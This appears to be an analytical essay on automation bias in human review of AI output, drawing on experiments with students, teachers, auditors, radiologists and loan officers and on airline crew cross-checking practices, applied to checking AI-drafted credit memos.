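When targets were rare, people needed more evidence to report one, with a criterion 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). They could still tell targets from other things about as well (sensitivity differed by 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37).

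The same shift could happen to a reviewer whose AI tool improves. Suppose she used to catch 93% of wrong figures and falsely flag 15% of correct ones, but she catches only 70% of wrong figures now that just 1% of all figures are wrong. (The catch rates match Wolfe's experiment, and the 15% is made up.) If her sensitivity has not changed, her false-flag rate must have fallen to about 2%. Among 1,000 figures, of which 10 are wrong, her higher criterion means she misses 2.3 more errors on average but raises about 125 fewer false flags. If each false flag takes ten minutes to resolve, she saves about 21 hours. That may well be sensible, unless one of the missed errors would change whether the bank should make the loan.

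Rarity also affects how long people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which participants looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare, and reported sooner that there was no target. Some of the misses, like those in the flight task, therefore happened because people did not look.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one increased detection. That remedy, short periods with frequent targets and feedback, also increased false alarms, as we would expect if it lowered the criterion for reporting a target.

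*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the searcher moves on, whereas the signals in older vigilance studies quickly disappeared. A memo also stays in view, so reviewing one resembles searching an image in this respect. But the effect may be weaker at a desk than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers rarely get that feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias may have inflated the average.

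It is also unclear what counts as a rare error in a memo. Even if only 1% of figures are wrong, a memo with 100 figures may well contain an error. A reviewer could therefore expect each figure to be right and still expect to find an error somewhere in the memo. In most of the experiments, participants gave one answer per image, so we can't tell from the results which expectation would guide her search.

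### When the machine's answer is a well-written explanation

In the flight task, a student could refute a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, but much of an AI draft is harder to refute. If the wholesaler's memo presents the effect of higher prices as growing demand, it might support this with a well-written paragraph about the food market. The reviewer has no gauge to check, so she has to think of price increases herself, and she may be less inclined to do so when she already has a plausible explanation.

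Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on how people respond to wrong answers of this kind, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Some participants could consult ChatGPT in a window within the survey as often as they liked. The researchers had given it hidden instructions to provide the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but a newer one would probably have made little difference because the researchers had fixed the answers in advance.

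The first experiment had 359 participants. The 121 without access to the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. They opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65% for participants without access, although the AI was wrong about half the time.

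Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. They consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission. In their view, someone who surrenders stops deliberating altogether.

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because more than half of the answers were wrong even without AI. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better estimate. An AI that gave wrong answers reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, averaged over all puzzles, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the AI had no effect on the other puzzles, it reduced accuracy by about 27 points on those where participants consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). In most of the other cases where participants accepted a wrong answer, they would probably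 have got the puzzle wrong anyway. By the same method, an AI that gave correct answers raised accuracy by about 46 points where participants consulted it.

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answer a participant gave, so their results also don't establish that people stopped thinking. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The experiments therefore can't distinguish failing to look for other answers from giving one's own doubts too little weight, a distinction Skitka's scenarios were designed to make.

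In the second experiment, 485 participants solved the puzzles, about half of them with only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among participants who used the chat at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. There was no reliable sign that the time limit made people worse at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Under time pressure, they still did far better with a correct AI than without AI.

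The third experiment tested whether payment for correct answers and immediate feedback would make people more critical of the AI. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants.

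| Puzzles solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave interpret this as a reduction in cognitive surrender. But pay and feedback also made participants much better at solving puzzles without AI, and someone who can solve a puzzle is better able to reject a wrong answer to it. The gap between participants' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong narrowed only from 38 to 36 percentage points.

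The bonus in the emissions experiment made no meaningful difference, so the feedback may have caused most of the effect here. It gave participants a chance to notice that the AI was often wrong, which a reviewer could not learn from a bonus alone.

As in the emissions experiment, attitudes mattered. Across all three experiments, participants' accuracy depended more on the AI's accuracy if they trusted AI more, and less if they did well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking.

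Shaw and Nave suspect that fluent, confident answers discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, because the AI always presented its answer confidently and with an explanation. A test would need to give some participants the same wrong answer in hesitant language or without the explanation.

Fluency could also mislead a reviewer by removing a sign of error. A junior analyst who doesn't understand lease liabilities will often write a vague or awkward paragraph about them, and an experienced reviewer learns to slow down at such passages. The incorrect passages in an AI draft may read as smoothly as the correct ones.

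Reviewers are probably more likely than the participants in these experiments to accept a wrong answer, for two reasons. The AI in the experiments was wrong on about half of the puzzles, whereas a reviewer whose tool is rarely wrong has less reason to doubt any particular answer. Participants could also ignore the AI. In the second experiment, 170 people opened the chat once or never, and they did about as well as people without AI, whether the AI was set to be right or wrong. A reviewer given a finished draft sees the machine's answer before forming her own, unless she works hers out before opening the draft.

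## Whether professionals trust AI too much or too little

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers, and a firm's professionals might do better. Experiments with professionals seem to contradict each other. Teachers and physicians followed wrong AI output, whereas auditors and radiologists gave too little weight to AI advice.

Part of this conflict comes from the design of the experiments. If the AI is always wrong, participants can trust it too much but never too little, and if its advice is always good, the reverse is true. A reviewer can make both mistakes on the same memo, for example by approving the wrong interest figure and replacing a sound sales forecast with her own guess.

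### Professionals who followed wrong answers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to each review one piece of student work that had been scored 5 out of 10. An on-screen list marked each of the work's five parts as correct or incorrect. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

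They also varied the number of correct parts. With four correct parts, the work deserved an 8, so a 5 was too harsh. With one correct part, it deserved a 2, so a 5 was too lenient. The teachers then entered the score they thought was right.

| Average distance from the fair score | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested score 3 points too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Suggested score 3 points too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

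When the suggested score was too harsh, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label, according to a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points (14%). When the suggested score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval was wide (−0.63 to 0.41), so the effect could have been as large as it was for harsh scores. A combined analysis did find that the effect differed between harsh and lenient scores.

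The label accounts for only a small part of the error that remained. A teacher who left the suggested score of 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. On average, teachers removed about half of that error when the score was too harsh and less when it was too lenient, whoever they thought had suggested it. They only had to count the correct parts on the screen. But some may have given partial credit for wrong parts, and no group graded without a suggested score, so we can't tell how strongly the 5 influenced them.

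The teachers deferred to AI even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let it grade. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight task relied on an aid they had underestimated. The AI label had a larger estimated effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh scores to the teachers' view of the grader's ability, though it is hard to be sure.

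The paper reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, but also that the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability. These findings are difficult to reconcile. The teachers also gave these ratings after entering their scores, so some may have been justifying the scores they had just given.

The teachers saw one score and never learned whether they had judged it well. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians many chances to discover that an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients and decided, one patient at a time, whether to treat them with a new drug. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because 70% of treated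 patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the ineffective drug at 68 and 47, respectively.

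The feedback was easy to misread because the physicians' treatment choices had shaped it. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. She could discover the error only by comparing the treated patients in the two groups.

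Following the classification was also reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. The AI label may not have mattered much, because Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among internet users in an earlier study that did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based.

### Auditors who discounted good advice

Auditors often judge estimates that depend on a discount rate, which converts future income into a value today. An asset that earns €1 million a year forever is worth €10 million at a rate of 10% and €12.5 million at 8%. A company that wants to look richer therefore has a reason to choose a low rate.

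*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026, *Contemporary Accounting Research*) reports two experiments in which experienced auditors assessed a rate that a client's management had set too aggressively. In every case, a valuation specialist with the same qualifications advised them that the rate was too aggressive, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied.

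Before the task, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill, often data analytics or IT, and others wrote about their strongest. When the advice relied heavily on AI, those who had written about a weakness gave it less weight, thought the specialist less competent, and accepted more of management's aggressive estimate. Those who had written about a strength did not discount such advice.

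Peecher and colleagues think that auditors who feel their skills are losing value protect themselves by dismissing the AI. An auditor might have good reasons to doubt a specialist who relies on AI, such as a bad experience with a similar tool. But such reasons can't explain why the writing task mattered, because writing about one's own skills gives an auditor no information about the specialist's accuracy.

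In its second experiment, *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) added a neutral group who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-heavy advice more weight than this group did. This may mean that auditors ordinarily discount such advice, or that thinking about their strengths made them more receptive than usual, which would be a disadvantage if the advice were wrong.

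*Man Versus Machine* (2022), an earlier experiment, found algorithm aversion without using a writing task. Auditors received evidence that contradicted management's estimate, either from a human specialist or from their firm's AI system. They proposed smaller adjustments to the estimate when the evidence came from the AI.

Auditors had trouble with advice before AI, however. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) describes research in which auditors rely too much on human specialists because they don't test the specialists' data and assumptions, and other research in which auditors ignore the specialists' work.

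### Radiologists and loan officers

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied an AI that was sometimes wrong, so participants could trust it too much or too little. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without two kinds of information: the AI's estimated probability of each disease and the patient's clinical history. Five experienced specialists provided the standard for a correct diagnosis.

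In one study of radiologists, an AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, and their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which they call automation neglect. This alone can't explain why the predictions didn't help on average, because someone who gives useful information too little weight should still benefit from it a little. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

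A made-up example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of a disease at 2 to 1, or 67%. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply her odds by 4. But the prediction is mostly based on the same shadow she saw, so it should multiply them by only 1.5, to 3 to 1 (75%). If she treats it as independent but gives it half the weight, she multiplies her odds by 2, the square root of 4, to 4 to 1 (80%). She moves too far because she ignores the overlap, even though she gives the AI less weight than an independent opinion would deserve.

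The reviewer of a credit memo could give too much weight to her agreement with an AI tool. If both take the value of a wholesaler's inventory from its balance sheet, their agreement is weak evidence that the inventory is worth that much.

The AI in this experiment came from a 2019 paper. With a more accurate model, radiologists would lose more by giving its predictions too little weight.

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, studied loan officers who could overrule an AI. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says the algorithm was already very accurate and following it was usually sensible. He attributes the better decisions to a small number of cases in which officers corrected its mistakes, and says too much disagreement made decisions worse. The article's introduction credits the improvement more broadly to officers who critically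 evaluated the AI's recommendations.

An officer who overrules a yes-or-no recommendation improves the decision only if the algorithm was wrong. Suppose it is wrong on 10 of 100 applications. If she overrules 10 recommendations at random, she will on average correct one mistake and create nine. To reduce the total number of errors, she has to be right in more than half of the cases she overrules, so errors must be more than five times as common in those cases as they are overall.

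When Lu's loan officers saw which factors the algorithm had relied on, they disagreed with it about as often as before, but more often when it was wrong, particularly where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. As a result, they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related result from an Asian microloan company, where evaluators did much better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

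Officers can also know things that the algorithm doesn't. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed small-business loans at a lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used soft information (knowledge that doesn't fit easily into a database, such as an impression of the owner). They added less when mentally tired or averse to algorithms. This was not a randomised experiment, so officers who collected more soft information may also have been better in other ways.

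### Possible explanations

People may stick with whatever answer they have first. The teachers started from the AI's score, while the auditors started from management's discount rate and then received AI-supported advice against it. Reluctance to change that first answer could therefore look like too much trust in AI among the teachers and too little among the auditors.

The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because everyone in the teacher experiment started from the same score of 5 and still corrected a harsh score less if it carried the AI label. The auditors also all started from management's rate. The starting point may explain why so much of the error remained under either label. A proper test would give the same AI output to two groups of similar professionals, one before they form an opinion and the other afterwards.

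Professionals might also resist an AI that competes with them and accept one that drafts for them. The auditors fit this explanation, since their reaction depended on whether they had just thought about their weaknesses. The teachers don't fit it well, because they were no harder on an AI grader's scores than on a colleague's, even though grading is a central part of their job. Perhaps the auditors felt more threatened because their firms were promoting digital skills they lacked, whereas nobody had told the teachers that their skills were out of date.

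If anything, these results suggest that people defer to AI more when they can check its answer. The teachers could check the score in seconds and still left much of the error in place, while the auditors discounted advice on a valuation that is hard to verify. In Lu's experiment, seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often officers disagreed with it but made their disagreements more accurate. Being able to check an answer may matter more for whether people overrule the AI in the right cases than for how much they trust it overall.

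The last possible explanation is effort. Teachers could enter an 8 as quickly as a 5, so the work of typing a correction can't explain why they kept harsh scores. Effort could matter more in an audit, where an auditor who dismisses the specialist's advice avoids an argument with the client about whether its accounts are wrong. A reviewer who changes one figure in a memo may also have to recalculate several ratios and rewrite the conclusion. Participants in the emissions experiment rejected fewer figures when they had to supply corrections.

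Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves. A very good AI could then lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one that keeps its user attentive.

These experiments differ in profession, task and AI quality, and none varied all four factors, so we can't say how much each factor contributes. The starting point and the effort of disagreeing seem most relevant to document review, because an AI draft supplies the first answer and makes approval the easiest choice.

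### Reviewing a draft or taking advice

Someone who gets an AI's advice while deciding a case needs a reason to follow that advice, but someone reviewing an AI's draft starts with its answer and keeps it unless they find a reason to change it.

| Experiment | What the professional started from | What the AI supplied | Closer to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goulas and colleagues | A score already given | The score, always wrong | Reviewing a draft |
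| Vinas and colleagues | A patient with an AI label | The label, always wrong | Between the two |
| Peecher and colleagues | Management's discount rate | Support for a specialist's good advice | Taking advice |
| Agarwal and colleagues | An X-ray | Probabilities, of varying accuracy | Taking advice |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | A loan application | A recommendation, usually right | Taking advice |

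Evidence that people trust AI too little comes mostly from tasks where they receive advice, while evidence that they trust it too much comes mostly from tasks closer to review. This suggests that automation bias is the bigger risk for someone checking a memo, but the evidence for that comes largely from teachers who each judged a single number.

Two further field experiments suggest that professionals do not always follow AI blindly or override it badly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found that arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions hardly changed experts' college admissions decisions. The experts were right to ignore these differences, but they might have ignored useful ones too. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to document review, in which giving a banker at a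 large European savings bank the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice. This suggests that the bankers did not spoil good advice, but approving everything would not have lowered the quality either.

Accounting software is another close comparison because the AI proposes how to classify a transaction and the accountant accepts or changes it. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study of 79 small and mid-sized firms by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie. Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. Seniors may also have had different clients or more authority to make changes, which could explain some of the difference. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, have registered an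 experiment that would randomly assign AI assistance among about 300 accountants.

Experiments on auditors who use generative AI have so far produced more evidence on its benefits than on missed errors. In *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs*, Wyle (2025), who runs the audit business of the software vendor Thomson Reuters, cites an experiment in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. AI might therefore help by suggesting risks that auditors had not considered, but counting the relevant risks does not show how many bad suggestions the auditors accepted.

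In their research proposal, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who automate work with generative AI will feel less motivated by the work itself and will therefore make worse judgments. They propose two experiments to test this prediction.

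## How airline crews catch each other's errors

Airline procedures specify which events call for a check, who speaks and how the other pilot must respond. Pilots therefore have much less discretion than a reviewer with a finished draft, who mostly decides for herself what to check and when.

An airliner normally has two pilots, a captain, who is in command, and a first officer. They usually take turns flying, and the one who isn't flying is the pilot monitoring, a role many airlines used to call the "pilot not flying". The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) makes both pilots responsible for watching the flight path. The pilot flying also controls the aircraft, while the pilot monitoring must raise any concern immediately. The pilot monitoring also handles the radio and other systems, but must never let these jobs interfere with watching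 the flight path.

*Monitoring Matters* (2013), guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, defines monitoring to include timely intervention. A pilot who notices a low speed but says nothing has therefore done only part of the job.

| Practice | What triggers it | Who speaks | What must follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing | A new phase of flight, such as the descent | The pilot flying states the plan and its limits | The pilot monitoring speaks up if the flight departs from the plan |
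| Callout | A value reaches a set point or leaves its range | Usually the pilot monitoring | The pilot flying corrects the problem or, if the rules require it, abandons the landing |
| Checklist | A set point in the flight, when the pilot flying calls for the list | The pilot monitoring reads each item and the pilot flying answers | The pilot monitoring cross-checks each item and declares the list complete |
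| Cross-check of an entry | A new altitude, heading or route | The pilot who made the entry points it out | The other pilot reads and confirms it |
| Escalation | A concern that the other pilot has not resolved | The pilot who noticed the problem | Firmer words, then an emergency warning or taking control |

### How the practices work

In a briefing, the pilot flying might say where she intends to start the descent and ask for a reminder if she misses that point. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends such requests because they make it less awkward to speak up, since a first officer who reminds the captain is then doing what the captain asked. Knowing the plan also lets the pilot monitoring check whether the aircraft is doing what his colleague intended. For a difficult approach, the pilots can also agree on target altitudes and decide to turn down any last-minute changes from air traffic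 control.

Some callouts are routine, such as "1,000 to go" when an aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude at which it should level off. Pilots make others only when something is wrong. Airlines set limits for speed, descent rate and other values at fixed heights during an approach. If the aircraft is still outside these limits at the last such height, typically 500 or 1,000 feet above the ground, the approach is unstable. The pilot monitoring must say so, and the pilot flying must then abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) suggests that airlines should also require earlier and more specific callouts, such as "twenty knots fast", because these tell a busy pilot what to fix.

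Most routine checklists are a second check. The pilots first set the switches from memory in a fixed order, then go through a list of the most important ones. For example, the pilot monitoring reads out "landing gear", and both pilots look. The pilot flying answers "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels are locked in place. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who answered "Closed" to "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error.

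Some airlines use double pointing for computer entries. One pilot points to a new entry, and the other also points to it and reads it aloud. This makes it harder to glance at a number without taking it in.

Pilots escalate a concern in four steps, which the CAA abbreviates as PACE: probe, alert, challenge, emergency. A pilot starts with a question and becomes more direct if the answer doesn't resolve the problem. As a last resort, the pilot can take over the controls.

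In an emergency there may be no time for all four steps. In 2007, a Boeing 737 was approaching Bournemouth when its automatic thrust control disconnected, and neither pilot noticed. The captain, who was monitoring, had just put away the checklist when he saw that the speed had fallen to 125 knots, 10 below the selected speed. He called "speed", took control and began a go-around, but he had caught the error so late that the correction was itself dangerous. The aircraft pitched up too steeply and stalled before the crew recovered.

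### From a wrong altitude to its correction

On one flight described by Berman and Dismukes, a controller cleared an aircraft that was descending through about 31,000 feet to continue to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude correctly, but the captain was distracted by conversation and never verified it. Suppose the first officer had set 21,000 instead. If she were flying with the autopilot on, and both pilots followed the Flight Safety Foundation's recommendations, the correction might go like this:

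1. Both pilots listen to the clearance. The captain reads "24,000" back to the controller, who can correct him if he misheard.
2. The first officer sets 21,000 by mistake and points to the display. The captain points to it too and reads out "21,000".
3. The captain notices the difference and says, "We were cleared to 24,000." If either pilot is unsure, they ask the controller.
4. The first officer changes the entry to 24,000, and both pilots point to it again.
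5. She selects a descent mode, and both pilots check that the autopilot has accepted it. At 25,000 feet, one of them calls "1,000 to go", and both watch the aircraft level off.

If the captain misses the error in step 2, he can still catch it when the first officer announces, "Out of 31,000 for 21,000," or at 25,000 feet, when the callout is due. He can then ask, "What altitude are we cleared to?" If that doesn't help, he can point out that the display is wrong, then tell the first officer to level off, and finally take control.

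A chime also sounds 1,000 feet before the altitude on the display. With the wrong entry, it would sound at 22,000 feet, when the aircraft was already 2,000 feet too low. Pilots who wait for the chime before making the callout therefore cannot catch this error in time.

The cross-check works because the captain heard the right altitude before he saw the entry, so he can compare the two in a second. Someone reviewing the wholesaler's credit memo doesn't know what the interest should be until she opens the accounts. If she and a colleague both pointed to €0.45 million and read it aloud, they would confirm only that the figure is in the draft.

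### What CRM adds

These procedures are of little use if a first officer is afraid to correct a captain. In 1979, after a series of accidents attributed partly to authoritarian captains, NASA held a workshop on teamwork in the cockpit. The workshop is widely credited as the origin of crew resource management (CRM), according to *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026).

The first courses, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, took place mostly in classrooms and drew on psychology and management training. They tried to change individual pilots' attitudes, teaching captains about leadership and junior pilots about assertiveness. In the mid-1980s the focus moved from individuals to the crew, and courses gave more attention to briefings, decision-making and stress. Airlines later extended the training to cabin crew and maintenance staff and made it part of technical training. By the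 late 1990s, courses treated human error as inevitable and taught crews to avoid errors, catch them or limit the damage.

Crew resource management (CRM) training now covers leadership, teamwork, decision-making and situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), as well as communication and workload. The law requires it for pilots and cabin crew. It complements the procedures that require a first officer to call out a low speed, because it is meant to make her willing to do so even when the captain seems sure of himself.

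### What 37 accidents show

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in each. Its staff identified 302 errors, of which 232 were primary errors, such as skipping a checklist or descending too low. The other 70 were failures to monitor or challenge, in which one crew member did not catch another's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 failures, the missed error was one that the NTSB considered a cause of the accident.

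The NTSB counted a monitoring failure only when it had enough evidence, and it sometimes counted one failure for several similar errors. It also could not tell whether a pilot had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and kept quiet. The 70 monitoring failures therefore don't mean that crews missed 30% of the 232 primary errors.

Bad decisions were especially likely to go unchallenged. They made up 22% of the primary errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones, whereas procedural errors made up 31% of the primary errors and 16% of the unchallenged ones. Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were failures to act, such as not abandoning an unstable approach. The NTSB suggests that failures to act are hard to challenge because there is no obvious moment to speak up, and a first officer may hope that the captain is about to act. Questioning a decision can also look like questioning the captain's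 authority, whereas there is little to dispute about a switch in the wrong position. Missing content in a credit memo is similarly hard to challenge because nothing prompts the reviewer to speak up.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally fly about equally often. Captains may choose to fly in bad weather, and they steer the aircraft on the ground, which could explain some of the imbalance. But after the NTSB excluded accidents in which such reasons might explain who was flying, the captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains flew half of all flights, a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 270 times. First officers may be less willing to challenge captains than captains are to challenge them, but the NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

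Like the published cases from consulting firms, accident records leave out the errors that someone caught in time. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors, each of which will cause an accident unless the other pilot catches it. Catching 990 would leave 10 accidents, and catching only 500 would leave 500. Every accident would involve a monitoring failure in both cases, so the share of accidents with such a failure can't be used to measure how often monitoring works. The NTSB acknowledges that it could not compare the accident crews with crews on successful flights.

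### What an observer saw on 60 ordinary flights

Finding out how often crews catch errors requires watching flights that end safely. Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, did this from the cockpit's spare seat on 60 flights at three airlines. He recorded every departure from procedure he saw, including trivial and perhaps justified ones, and whether anyone corrected it. Dismukes and Berman call these "deviations" because not all were errors.

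| Type of deviation | Observed | Caught | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Dismukes and Berman call the overall catch rate of 18% disquieting. However, about two-thirds of the deviations were lapses in the checks themselves, such as a late callout. The 35% rate for deviations in operating the aircraft is a better guide to how often crews catch the errors that the checks are meant to find. Even this rate may understate how often pilots notice deviations, because Berman could not tell when a pilot had seen one and let it pass.

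The share of deviations that crews corrected also varied greatly within each type. Crews corrected 14 of 18 deviations in using the autopilot's control panel and 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems, but only 1 of 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman think that crews caught more of the deviations with conspicuous consequences. A wrong autopilot setting can turn the aircraft the wrong way, but failing to verify a correct setting has no effect on the flight.

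The "1,000 to go" callout was late or missing 137 times. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots didn't make it on time in about a third of cases, often making it only after the chime. They doubt telling pilots to try harder would help much, because the callout is due within a few seconds at a busy time. They suggest that airlines might accept some late callouts and focus on preventing wrong altitude entries.

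Repeating a check did not always help. On one flight that Berman observed, the first officer forgot to set the cabin pressurisation system, and the crew missed the error on two checklists that covered it. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrong pressurisation setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. Pilots tend to see a switch in the position where they expect it, so a second look can fail for the same reason as the first. An accident database would include the Helios flight but not the one Berman observed.

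Few deviations had serious consequences. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while about 9% led to an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly configured system. Pilots also had many opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of such opportunities. The flights were safe even though crews left most deviations uncorrected, because pilots did most things right and several safeguards usually had to fail before an error mattered.

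The 11 unstable approaches are harder to dismiss as minor. In 8 of them, the crew continued the landing even though the aircraft was still outside the limits at the height by which it had to be stable. All 8 became stable before touchdown, one of them at only 200 feet above the ground. A crew that does this several times without harm may come to think the limit is stricter than necessary.

Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations made by the first officer flying, while first officers who were monitoring caught only 12.1% of those made by the captain flying. The observations can't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or spoke up less often about the ones they noticed. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint at an error, while captains tended to give a command. Pilots of either rank most often said they had stayed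 silent because the error seemed too minor, and next most often because they hadn't noticed it.

Crews also made fewer deviations after their first day together, averaging 13.9 per flight compared with 18.6 on the first day. This fits the NTSB's finding that 11 of the 15 accidents for which it had the information happened on the pilots' first day together. Both samples are small, however, and only 18 of the flights Berman observed had newly paired crews.

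Dismukes and Berman cite other studies in which crews caught a larger share of errors: 36% in an earlier set of cockpit observations and 63% in a flight simulator. Their own figure may be lower because Berman recorded even very minor deviations, and because a simulator doesn't fully reproduce the pressures of a real flight. Berman was also the only observer on each flight, so nobody could check his counts, and he probably missed some deviations while taking notes.

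The Flight Safety Foundation reports that crews rated poor or marginal at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding. This is some evidence that monitoring matters, but the ratings and error counts came from the same programme of cockpit observations, so an observer who saw a crew mishandle an error may well have rated its monitoring lower as a result.

### Whether CRM training works

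There is better evidence that CRM training improves attitudes and behaviour than that it improves safety. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews of the training, neither limited to aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses and reported that their attitudes and behaviour had improved, but neither review could determine whether organisations had become safer.

A trainee's report of her own behaviour is also weaker evidence than an observer's record of it. A first officer may believe that she now speaks up more, yet say nothing when a captain continues an unstable approach. Attitudes also tend to return to their former levels without recurrent training, according to guidance from the US aviation regulator that the NTSB quotes, which was based on research by NASA and the regulator. The NTSB therefore wanted pilots to practise challenging errors in simulators, if necessary by having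 the pilot flying make a mistake on purpose.

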